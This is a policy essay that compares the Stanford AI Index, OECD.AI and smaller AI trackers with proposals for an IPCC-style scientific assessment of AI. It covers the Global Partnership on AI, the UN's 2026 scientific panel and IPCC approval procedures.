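# The Stanford AI Index and OECD AI reports compared with an IPCC for AI

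## What the Stanford AI Index and the OECD publish, and how they compile it

Stanford University's yearly AI Index and OECD.AI, the observatory run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), already gather data on artificial intelligence. Some people conclude that AI therefore needs no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body founded in 1988 through which scientists assess climate research for governments, which then approve the summary line by line. Others answer that summaries of data cannot replace an authoritative judgement, requested or approved by governments, of AI's risks.

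### Generating evidence, synthesising it, forming consensus

A tracker, meaning a regularly updated collection of indicators, can do part of the work of an IPCC for AI. Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the scientific work behind AI policy into three tasks. Generating evidence means producing new information, as a researcher does with an experiment or a company with a disclosure. Synthesising evidence means gathering existing evidence and putting it into a form that policymakers can use. Forming consensus means bringing experts together to establish what they agree on, which can include where the uncertainty lies and how to reduce it.

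Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, shows the difference. Estimating the compute behind one model generates evidence, and collecting and charting thousands of these estimates synthesises it. The Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no chart can establish whether that threshold was sensible. Bommasani describes a literature in which some researchers defend compute thresholds, others reject compute as a poor proxy for risk, and others would accept it only in combination with other measures. Consensus formation means settling that dispute, or at least mapping it precisely.

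Bommasani's central claim is that nobody forms consensus for AI policy. He regards the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as the best synthesis available, and thinks it should stay a synthesis. He would give the job of forming consensus to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. He described a "complete void" in 2025, before the UN General Assembly appointed its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026. He works at the Stanford institute that publishes the AI Index and is acknowledged as a contributor to the 2026 edition, but he does not include the Index among his candidates for the role.

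He adds in a footnote that duplication does little harm in most scientific work, where overlapping projects can check one another. It may do damage when the goal is consensus, because each body would give policymakers its own collective view. Ten rival IPCCs would therefore probably be a problem, even though ten trackers would not.

### The AI Index

The Index, which collects quantitative data on AI, grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford project that asks panels of experts to judge AI's effects on society. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018), AI100's first report, in September 2016, examined eight areas of urban life that AI was starting to affect. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) credits the computer scientist Yoav Shoham as the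 Index's founding director, and *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) dates its tracking of the field from 2017.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now publishes the Index and describes it as an independent initiative. The Index's mission, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, is to provide "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data", which the staff do by tracking, collating, distilling and visualizing. These are all tasks of synthesis, and the mission statement does not mention assessment.

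A small staff writes the report under a steering committee, which had eighteen members for the 2026 edition. Most work at universities, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) also lists members from Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. Six of the eighteen were new members, announced in January (Stanford HAI, 2026), including a specialist in medical genetics and a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency. The membership has changed again since the spring. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* page now lists Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's research arm, as co-chair with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California. It lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-chaired the committee from 2019 to 2024, as emeritus. None of the eighteen represented a government, although the report gave the OECD as Clark's second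 affiliation.

The report shows its supporting partners as a page of logos. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an outside summary, names them as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and, new this year, the IT firm Infosys. Google and OpenAI are the two companies with the most models in the Index's count for 2025. The Index is therefore more independent of governments than of the industry it measures. This is not evidence that anyone has distorted a figure, and most of the figures come from other sources.

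The report lists seven organisations that provided data. Epoch AI, a research group, supplies the records of AI models. Quid supplies investment figures, drawing on two commercial databases of companies. Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 51,000 websites, and Zeki follows the careers of 658,000 AI specialists outside China. The other three are GitHub, LinkedIn and the consultancy McKinsey. The Index team also produces some data. To count papers on responsible AI, for instance, it searched the programmes of six conferences for keywords, checked the ambiguous ones by hand, and had a language model classify the rest from titles and abstracts.

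The 2026 edition, the ninth, is more than 400 pages long. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

### Following a number to its source

One of the first figures in the AI Index report is the number of "notable AI models" each country produced. The data comes from Epoch AI, whose database holds more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. Epoch AI says it runs an automated search for new releases every week and that its staff add other models by hand.

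Staff then mark some of the models as notable. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, any one of these is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- equivalent historical significance;
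- the discretion of Epoch's staff, for a model they consider at least as notable as the rest.

These rules make it hard for new academic models to qualify. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Once somebody has spent $500 million on a model, the threshold is $5 million, which few university groups can pay. Citations take years to accumulate, so hardly any recent model will qualify through them. A new academic model therefore needs to set a record or be judged notable by Epoch's staff. The Index reports that industry produced 93 of the 102 notable models of 2025 and academia alone produced two. Industry surely does dominate, but the rules probably exaggerate its lead somewhat.

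The Index team takes a snapshot of Epoch's list and sorts the models by country. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it has an affiliation there, so a model with authors in different countries can be counted more than once. The counts for the eight places in the 2025 chart add up to 107, although the total is 102 models.

Readers can check how firm the counts are by comparing two versions of the same edition. The chapter as first published, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), uses a snapshot from 12 February. The current full report uses one from 22 April, nine days after the launch.

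| Notable models of 2025 | Snapshot of 12 February | Snapshot of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| All models | 95 | 102 |

The American count rose by 18% in ten weeks. The main reason is that Epoch keeps adding both old and new models, and its staff say that less prominent releases can take months to enter the database. The Index notes in a footnote that yearly totals may differ from those in the previous edition for this reason. But late additions can't fully explain the change, because the United States gained nine models while the total rose by only seven. Epoch or the Index team must also have removed some models or reassigned some to a different country.

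The citation threshold in the definition has also changed, from 1,000 in Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* to 5,000 in the current inclusion rules. The questions-and-answers page for the current database still gives 1,000. The stricter threshold can change the count for past years as well, if Epoch applies it to models already in the database.

Both versions of the chapter open by stating that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but a revised figure contradicts this. The chart that sorts models by type of access shows 98 models for 2024, and the revision raised its 2025 total from 95 to 102. According to a footnote, totals in this chart may not match those elsewhere in the chapter, so the true 2025 total could still be higher or lower than the 2024 one. The broad pattern is more reliable, since the ratio of American to Chinese models was about 1.7 to 1 in both snapshots.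 The team also corrected at least one plain error between the versions, changing the number of people whose drinking needs are exceeded by the yearly water use of OpenAI's GPT-4o model from 12 million to 1.2 million.

Other figures rest on a single outside survey. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) chapter reports that the share of organisations using AI rose from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from an online survey that McKinsey ran in June and July of that year, which received 1,993 responses from 105 countries. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP and counted an organisation as using AI if it did so in at least one business function. 38% of respondents said they worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, though few organisations are that large.

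So 88% is the weighted share of respondents who say that their employer uses AI somewhere. The chapter describes the results as self-reported and "directional". Such caveats are often lost in a synthesis, and here they are lost within one document. The summary at the front of the report states only that organisational adoption reached 88%.

The benchmark scores in the chapter on technical performance come from public leaderboards and from companies' own papers and product announcements. According to the appendix, the team assumes the companies' scores are accurate. This is a reasonable shortcut for a yearly compendium, but an assessment in the IPCC's sense would have to include a judgment of how reliable the scores are.

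The Index also contains judgements. The 2026 edition discusses whether AI companies will run out of human-written text to train on and whether AI-generated text could fill the gap. It reviews several papers and states that "the consensus remains largely unchanged": there is no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for the shortage in the first, general phase of training. That may well be right, but the report doesn't explain how the consensus was established, how many experts share it or how confident they are. The headline finding that responsible AI "is not keeping pace" with capability is also an interpretation of the data, though one they support. For such judgements, readers have to rely on the editorial team, which is a capable one.

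### OECD.AI

The OECD's members are governments, mostly of rich democracies, so its AI observatory, OECD.AI, is closer to official policy than Stanford's report. The members adopted AI Principles in 2019, and the OECD launched the observatory in February 2020 to help countries put them into practice. Staff of the OECD secretariat in Paris run the site with help from outside expert groups. Member governments fund the OECD through regular contributions and voluntary ones for particular projects. Committees of government delegates approve many OECD papers before publication, though this process is much less demanding than the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

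The oldest part of the observatory is a database of national AI policies, which the OECD maintains with the European Commission. It collects information on more than a thousand strategies, laws and programmes, much of it supplied by national officials. The database shows which countries have an AI strategy and which ministry is in charge of it, but not whether the policies work.

The company reporting framework of the Hiroshima process works similarly, with companies as the source. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code, such as how they identify risks or secure their models. It publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them, but does not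 audit them, so they are evidence of what companies are willing to state. Some of the information was not public before.

The OECD uses expert judgement in its AI Capability Indicators, which it released in a trial version in June 2025. The indicators compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, from tasks that computers mastered long ago to the full range of human ability in that area. More than fifty specialists, including computer scientists and psychologists, worked on the scales over about five years. They described what a system at each level can do, then placed current systems on the scales using benchmark results and, where good benchmarks were missing, their own judgement.

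The first ratings put the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. AI has changed a lot in the two years since, so the ratings should not be read as a description of today's models. To produce them, named experts looked at mixed evidence and committed to a single answer, which is much closer to scientific assessment than anything in the policy database. However, the scales rate only what AI can do and do not cover how dangerous it is.

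The OECD.AI Index, new in 2026, compares how far countries have put the AI Principles into practice. Stanford has a similar tool, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares 36 countries. Whoever compiles such a comparison has to decide which indicators to include and how to combine them, and those decisions can affect a country's standing as much as anything its government did.

### Epoch AI, METR and the MIT repository

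Three smaller trackers provide information that the two large ones leave out. According to its *Data on AI Models* (2025) page, Epoch AI updates its dataset daily, makes it free to download, and labels estimates by reliability: a "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of three, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of thirty. METR, a non-profit organisation, runs its own tests of AI agents. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, is the only one of the three that focuses on risk. It began as a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 43 earlier classifications, sorted by cause and by field. The catalogue lists risks that have been described in print, but does not estimate how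 likely or serious they are.

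## The case that existing reports are enough

Trackers gather and chart evidence without settling what experts dispute. A person can grant that and still conclude that AI needs no panel like the IPCC, by an argument in five steps:

1. Policymakers who deal with AI need reliable data.
2. Trackers such as the AI Index and OECD.AI already supply it, yearly or more often, openly and at low cost.
3. The important data still missing sits inside AI companies, and a new panel could not compel them to hand it over either.
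4. A panel run by governments would add delay and politics.
5. So effort should go into better trackers.

Few writers state the whole argument. Almost everyone accepts the first step, including people who want a panel. Stanford HAI makes most of the second step's claim about its own Index. The US government and some free-market think tanks accept a version of the fourth step but don't draw the conclusion. Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, comes closest to the conclusion because he wants the UN to use an existing body instead of building a new one, but he is discussing institutions, not data reports.

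The case that existing reports are enough has a gap, because policymakers may need more than data. An early objection to the IPCC comparison offers a way to close it. Eline Chivot's *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* (2018) argues that the IPCC's approach may suit climate science, where she sees an objective truth to find, but cannot resolve ethical questions about AI or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. If so, the choices that remain once the data is in are political, and governments should make them themselves. That seems right for some questions and wrong for others. Whether a particular model would help an amateur make a biological weapon is a question of fact, which a minister can't answer by consulting voters' values. Chivot also said that similar initiatives already existed, but she listed UN and EU bodies, not the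 AI Index, and she wanted the money to go into AI research and adoption.

The third step is strong, though it has few named defenders. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that policymakers have limited insight into how companies identify and manage risks in practice. A panel of scientists without legal powers could only ask the companies, as the OECD already does with its Hiroshima questionnaire. Only a law can compel disclosure, and a parliament can pass one without a panel. But the third step also weakens the fifth. If companies hold the missing data, a better tracker can't get it either, and the only argument left for trackers is that they are a cheaper way to work with the same public evidence.

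The UN's new AI panel partly counters the objection that an IPCC for AI would be slow. Its 40 experts completed their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But founding the panel took much longer, and existing trackers don't need that start-up time. Governments committed to the panel in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) followed eleven months later. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they presented the report that July.

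### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments have tried to build an IPCC for AI before, and the attempt ended up as part of the OECD. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. In a draft of the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the participants undertook to make it "a global point of reference" for understanding and sharing research results on AI.

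By the start of 2020 every member of the G7 except the United States supported the plan. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that the White House considered the body unnecessary bureaucracy and thought its excessive caution could slow AI development. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, feared that it "could be too heavy-handed" and said that it looked set to duplicate work at the OECD.

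Duplication was one of the US objections. According to WIRED, the work Parker had in mind was the OECD's network of expert advisers and its AI Principles, which she liked partly because they were not too restrictive. She wasn't arguing that published data made a panel redundant, and OECD.AI did not open until that February.

The United States joined in May 2020, when the project launched as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, said that he and his colleagues had been careful to establish that it would not set standards or make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China* reported that he also presented the partnership as a check on China's approach to AI.

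Wyckoff writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that US membership led to the name change, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. But WIRED was using the new name months before the United States joined, so perhaps the founders changed it during the negotiations.

Wyckoff finds three weaknesses in what followed, the first of which was the structure. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups and the wider group of experts that was supposed to emulate an IPCC for AI. Two countries therefore organised all the substantive work, and the other members felt little ownership of it.

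Funding was also uncertain. To attract members, the founders let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government's research centre. This uncertainty drove staff away and slowed the early work. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. He calls this "not a lot of money", which somewhat weakens the argument that trackers are better because they cost less.

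He considers the confusion over GPAI's mission the most fundamental fault. The experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, but the US and some large European governments insisted from the start that policy was their own responsibility and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents.

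GPAI ceased to be a separate body after a dispute over hosting. The OECD housed its secretariat under an agreement that was due to expire in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging GPAI with the OECD's AI work. In its concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) listed "reducing costs and duplication" among the benefits. Under the proposal, a single secretariat would replace two overlapping ones, and the annual fee for members outside the OECD would fall from €54,000 to €20,000. The partners announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024, with 44 countries taking part, according to the OECD (2024).

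The GPAI merger is a helpful precedent for the view that the existing reports are enough. Governments tried for four years to copy the IPCC, then handed the work to an organisation that was already doing much of it. But the duplication described in the concept note was mostly administrative. The merger also left governments with a great deal of control, because a plenary of member countries must approve by consensus every report that carries the GPAI name. The objection that governments interfere in the text of panel reports therefore applies to this arrangement too.

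Wyckoff advised the UN to bring existing networks together, to "resist the urge to build a new organization", and not to value inclusiveness above speed and capacity. He thinks a web of overlapping institutions is more agile than a single central one and harder for any one interest to capture. He is well placed to know but not neutral, since he concluded that the work belonged at the OECD, where he had been a director. According to his Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*, he led the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade and oversaw both the creation of its working party on AI and the hosting of GPAI. He retired in July 2023, according to his OECD.AI profile. His account of the budget and the fees fits GPAI's own documents, but his judgement that the merger "will address these problems" was a forecast.

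### Objections to the IPCC as a model

Other opponents think the IPCC is a bad model. In 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called for an IPCC-style expert body on AI safety. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered him that December in a Fox News opinion article, *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*.

Melugin argues that the IPCC politicises what should be objective science by letting political representatives shape its final reports. She adds that it selects authors opaquely, includes too narrow a range of views, and has sensationalised the science in its summaries for policymakers. Her article gives no examples of a distorted passage. The charges of political editing and alarmism are also harder to reconcile than she suggests, because the governments that approve each summary line by line include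 oil exporters, which have an interest in toning it down.

Her point about rivalry is more specific to AI. She writes that Schmidt's plan assumes good faith, even though the United States is racing China for supremacy and the European Union has fined American technology companies billions of dollars. Governments would be judging their competitors' products. The AI Index is less exposed to this problem because no government is represented on its steering committee, although several AI companies are.

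Melugin's last argument is that knowledge about AI is scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, so no small group can gather it all and plan around it. This may be a good reason to distrust central planning, but a panel that assesses evidence need not plan anything. If it did rule out expert panels, it would also count against an editorial team at Stanford that tries to summarise the whole field in one report. In Fox News she attacks the IPCC model and recommends markets, but she does not discuss the AI Index or the OECD, or defend their reports as a substitute.

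Her colleague James Broughel comes closer to addressing the difference between synthesis and consensus. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that official statements from international bodies encourage groupthink, pressure scientists into "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics. Publishing a table of benchmark scores does not create that pressure. His objection is weaker against a panel that publishes its disagreements, which Bommasani considers part of forming consensus.

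Experts can also produce a political text without government involvement. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the definition of AI in the UN panel's first report, which was a consensus of the panel's 40 members. Salvaggio thinks the wording, apparently meant to be neutral, obscures the people who design and train AI systems. This supports the fourth step, but it doesn't favour the trackers much, because he traces the same drift through earlier policy definitions, starting with the OECD's.

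Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, worries more about whether new government bodies would survive than about bias, and calls them "politically fragile". The US government set up an AI Safety Institute with a budget of $10 million, then renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025. The British government also renamed its institute and narrowed its scope, even though it had £100 million and strong technical staff.

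Wallsten finds universities and industry-funded bodies unreliable too, so this is weaker support than it seems for leaving the work to independent trackers. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though it was influential and still had funders. The AI Index belongs to a university institute and has Google and OpenAI among its supporters, so it is open to both risks.

Wallsten also does not think better data would be enough. He believes the field lacks basic concepts like those RAND Corporation researchers developed for nuclear strategy after 1948, such as second-strike capability. He therefore wants a new independent institution with about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and an endowment its donors could not take back. It would study how companies and states behave, so it would not need access to secret models. He says it would complement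 the UN's panel by producing research for the panel to assess.

### The United States and the UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 and lists the resolution as adopted without a vote. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American statement on it. The US delegate did complain that day about work "duplicative of UN efforts", in the summary's words, but this was about a different resolution, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States.

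American opposition became explicit in September 2025, when Kratsios, back in the White House, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI (Axios, 2025). When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 members, the US delegate demanded a recorded vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

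The US delegate gave sovereignty as one reason. She also called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that receives its reports, "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Finally, she said that the UN should keep to its core missions, such as peace and security, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. US officials repeated the general position later in the year. Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported a similar speech in June by under secretary of state Jacob Helberg.

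The American statements of 2025 and 2026 object to the panel on grounds of authority and competition, not duplication, so it would be a mistake to cite the US government in support of the view that existing reports are enough. Anyone can check a claim of duplication by comparing what the panel publishes with what the AI Index and the OECD publish, and the objection fails if the panel does something different. The objection that the UN should not do this work is about authority, and it would apply even if no tracker existed and the panel's reports were excellent. Parker made both kinds of objection in 2020.

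The American objection also applies more to regulation than to the UN Panel, which publishes a yearly assessment synthesising and analysing existing research and has no power to regulate. The worry may be that assessments lead to rules. That is reasonable, but it applies to the AI Index too, because the Index informs legislators.

A better duplication argument would have been that the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts had updated that same year, already does something close to "synthesise and analyse existing research". But that argument would show only that two expert assessments overlap, not that trackers can replace both.

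### Needless, or badly designed?

This leaves GPAI as the best evidence that existing reports are enough, but it may show only that GPAI was badly designed. Wyckoff calls GPAI "the right idea at the right time" and faults its control by two countries, its unreliable funding and its members' differing understandings of its mission. He does not claim that the experts found their questions already answered in OECD publications. On his account, the OECD filled a gap that GPAI had left.

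GPAI also never properly tried the IPCC's method. The American condition that it make no policy didn't rule the method out, since the IPCC makes no policy either. But governments steered the partnership towards practical tools, and its experts wanted to write recommendations, so its record isn't evidence that a scientific assessment of AI would be redundant.

A defender of the trackers can answer that the design's flaws came from deliberate choices. The founders kept contributions low to attract members, and governments restricted the mission to keep policy for themselves. The next panel has to deal with the same governments. The UN Panel's supporters have avoided some of these problems by giving it one main product, a yearly report, and by outvoting the United States instead of bargaining over the panel's purpose. The tradeoff is that the US government opposes the panel, and the United States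 produced 59 of the 102 notable models in the AI Index's latest count.

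## The case for an assessment that governments mandate or approve

Supporters of an IPCC for AI disagree about how much say governments should have in it. Governments can mandate an assessment, which means asking experts for it but leaving the findings to them. They can also approve the text, as the IPCC's members do with its summaries. Approval makes a report much slower to write, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later.

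### Three proposals

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt made the proposal that Melugin later attacked. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), published two weeks before the Bletchley summit, they wrote that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the biggest risks lie. Their International Panel on AI Safety would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines, but would not do its own research or propose policy. A fuller version of the proposal, published that month, had five more signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

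Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers to lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats", so their plan leaves out the part of the IPCC that makes it intergovernmental, and Melugin's complaint about politicians editing science doesn't really apply to it. A bigger problem is that a tracker could answer many of the questions they list, such as which models exist, their specifications and who is deploying them. Only the questions about risk and about where models might be in three years clearly need expert judgement. Suleyman and Schmidt also expected companies to tell a trusted body more than they tell the public, even before any law required it.

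*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed an observatory closer to a very large tracker. It would keep a database of AI incidents, a register of the most influential AI systems, and shared data on spending, geography and uses. Working groups would study AI's effects on areas such as jobs and healthcare, and a yearly report would include predictions, mostly for the next two to three years.

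Mulgan and colleagues called existing efforts, including OECD.AI, "a crucial beginning", and suggested that their proposed observatory's yearly report could build on the AI Index. But they saw a wide gap between how scientists think about AI and how governments and the public do, and thought nobody was advising the world on both risks and opportunities. Unlike the IPCC, the observatory might also offer governments model laws, which would make it harder to present as neutral.

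The most detailed plan gives governments a larger role and draws on a July 2024 workshop held by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so there should be two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse its list of questions.

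Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the scientists' report, including the OECD, on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusiveness. They rated the OECD "strong" on competence, because it already produces yearly expert reports on global issues, and "mixed" on the other three. It generally decides by consensus among its 38 member governments, most of them aligned with the West. China is not a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Pouget and colleagues still thought the OECD was arguably a more reliable choice than the young network of national AI safety institutes.

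All three proposals would use the trackers' work or involve their publishers. People who think existing reports are enough disagree with the proposals about whether someone should also judge what the data means, and on whose authority.

### How the IPCC writes a report

An IPCC report begins with scoping, in which governments decide what they want to know. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* page, member governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's bureau nominate experts, who draft an outline. The governments then decide whether to go ahead, and they agree on the report's scope, schedule and budget. The AI Index team chooses its own topics, so it may miss what governments most need to know, and no government has committed to considering its findings.

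Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau selects from them, looking for a balance of disciplines, regions, gender and experience. The sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, had more than 700 selected authors, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025). An assessment needs more people than a tracker that mostly reports numbers, because a small team judging what a whole literature supports can easily mistake its own view for the field's.

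IPCC authors write a first draft, and outside experts volunteer to review it. Experts and governments then review the second draft and a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have considered every comment. The IPCC publishes all the comments with the authors' responses, so a reader who doubts a sentence can find out who objected to it and why the authors kept it. The AI Index has no comparable public record of objections.

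Authors must also state how sure they are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set common rules for this. One scale expresses confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The other expresses the probability of an outcome, and GreenFacts, a site that summarises scientific reports, reproduces it:

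| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as *extremely likely* for 95–100%. In 2013, the IPCC wrote that it was *extremely likely* that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. It had called a similar claim *likely* in 2001 and *very likely* in 2007, so governments could see the case getting stronger. A temperature tracker could have shown the warming just as well, but not how sure scientists were about its cause.

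In the last step, approval, government delegates meet the authors in a plenary session and go through the summary line by line until they all agree. The chapters get a weaker endorsement, which the IPCC (2024) calls acceptance. Governments agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, but don't negotiate their wording. Afterwards the authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only to keep them consistent with the summary, and must list those changes in writing.

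Buck and colleagues call the result a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus" and say that governments in the UN climate talks don't usually question it. No tracker can offer this, because a diplomat who dislikes a figure in the AI Index can ignore it. If the diplomat's government had approved the figure, the diplomat would have to explain why the government's position had changed.

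### The 2014 mitigation summary

Governments also use approval to protect their interests. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve the Summary for Policymakers of the IPCC's report on ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He said they removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable, because a single objection can hold up the whole document. He suggested calling it a summary *by* policymakers. Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, after several developing countries objected to them.

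The usual reply is that the underlying chapters stayed intact. Stavins's chapter still covers the material cut from the summary, and the income figures are still in the full report. According to Live Science, authors can also veto any text they consider inaccurate. This should stop delegates from inserting false statements, though they can still delete accurate text.

I think the reply is only half convincing, because far more ministers will read a summary than a chapter.

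The summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report is 34 pages long, and Buck and colleagues put the full report at around 8,000 pages. The Berlin episode supports Melugin's charge that governments shape the text, but not her charge of sensationalism, since the delegates made the summary blander. Governments would probably make similar cuts to an AI summary that needed their approval, and a chart of computing power by country would be an obvious candidate.

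### Two AI reports with a mandate but no approval

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 requested the International AI Safety Report, at first for one year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February and state that the writers had "full discretion over its content". Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback on a draft. Senior researchers, companies and civil society groups also commented, and the writers adopted the suggestions they considered appropriate.

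An adviser who disagrees can therefore object to the report but not block it. Pouget and colleagues report that the Irish representative published a brief dissent to the 2024 interim version, calling its general tone "excessively negative". In an IPCC plenary, Ireland could have delayed the summary until the other delegates changed the wording.

The countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Britain, France and Germany, but not the United States. The US government had backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the new one, but then declined to sign. Even the governments that backed the new edition have not endorsed its findings. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent their views.

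The trackers and the Safety Report share some staff and data. The report's writers include Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Nestor Maslej, who edited earlier editions of the AI Index, and its scenarios use new OECD research. But it lacks the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for likelihood. The executive summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. An IPCC author would have to say whether dramatic acceleration was *unlikely* or *about as likely as not*, which would be more useful to a minister and easier to prove wrong.

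In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly mandated the UN Panel to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs as needed. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution limits their work to non-military AI, so they can't assess autonomous weapons.

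No plenary of governments oversees the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology firm.

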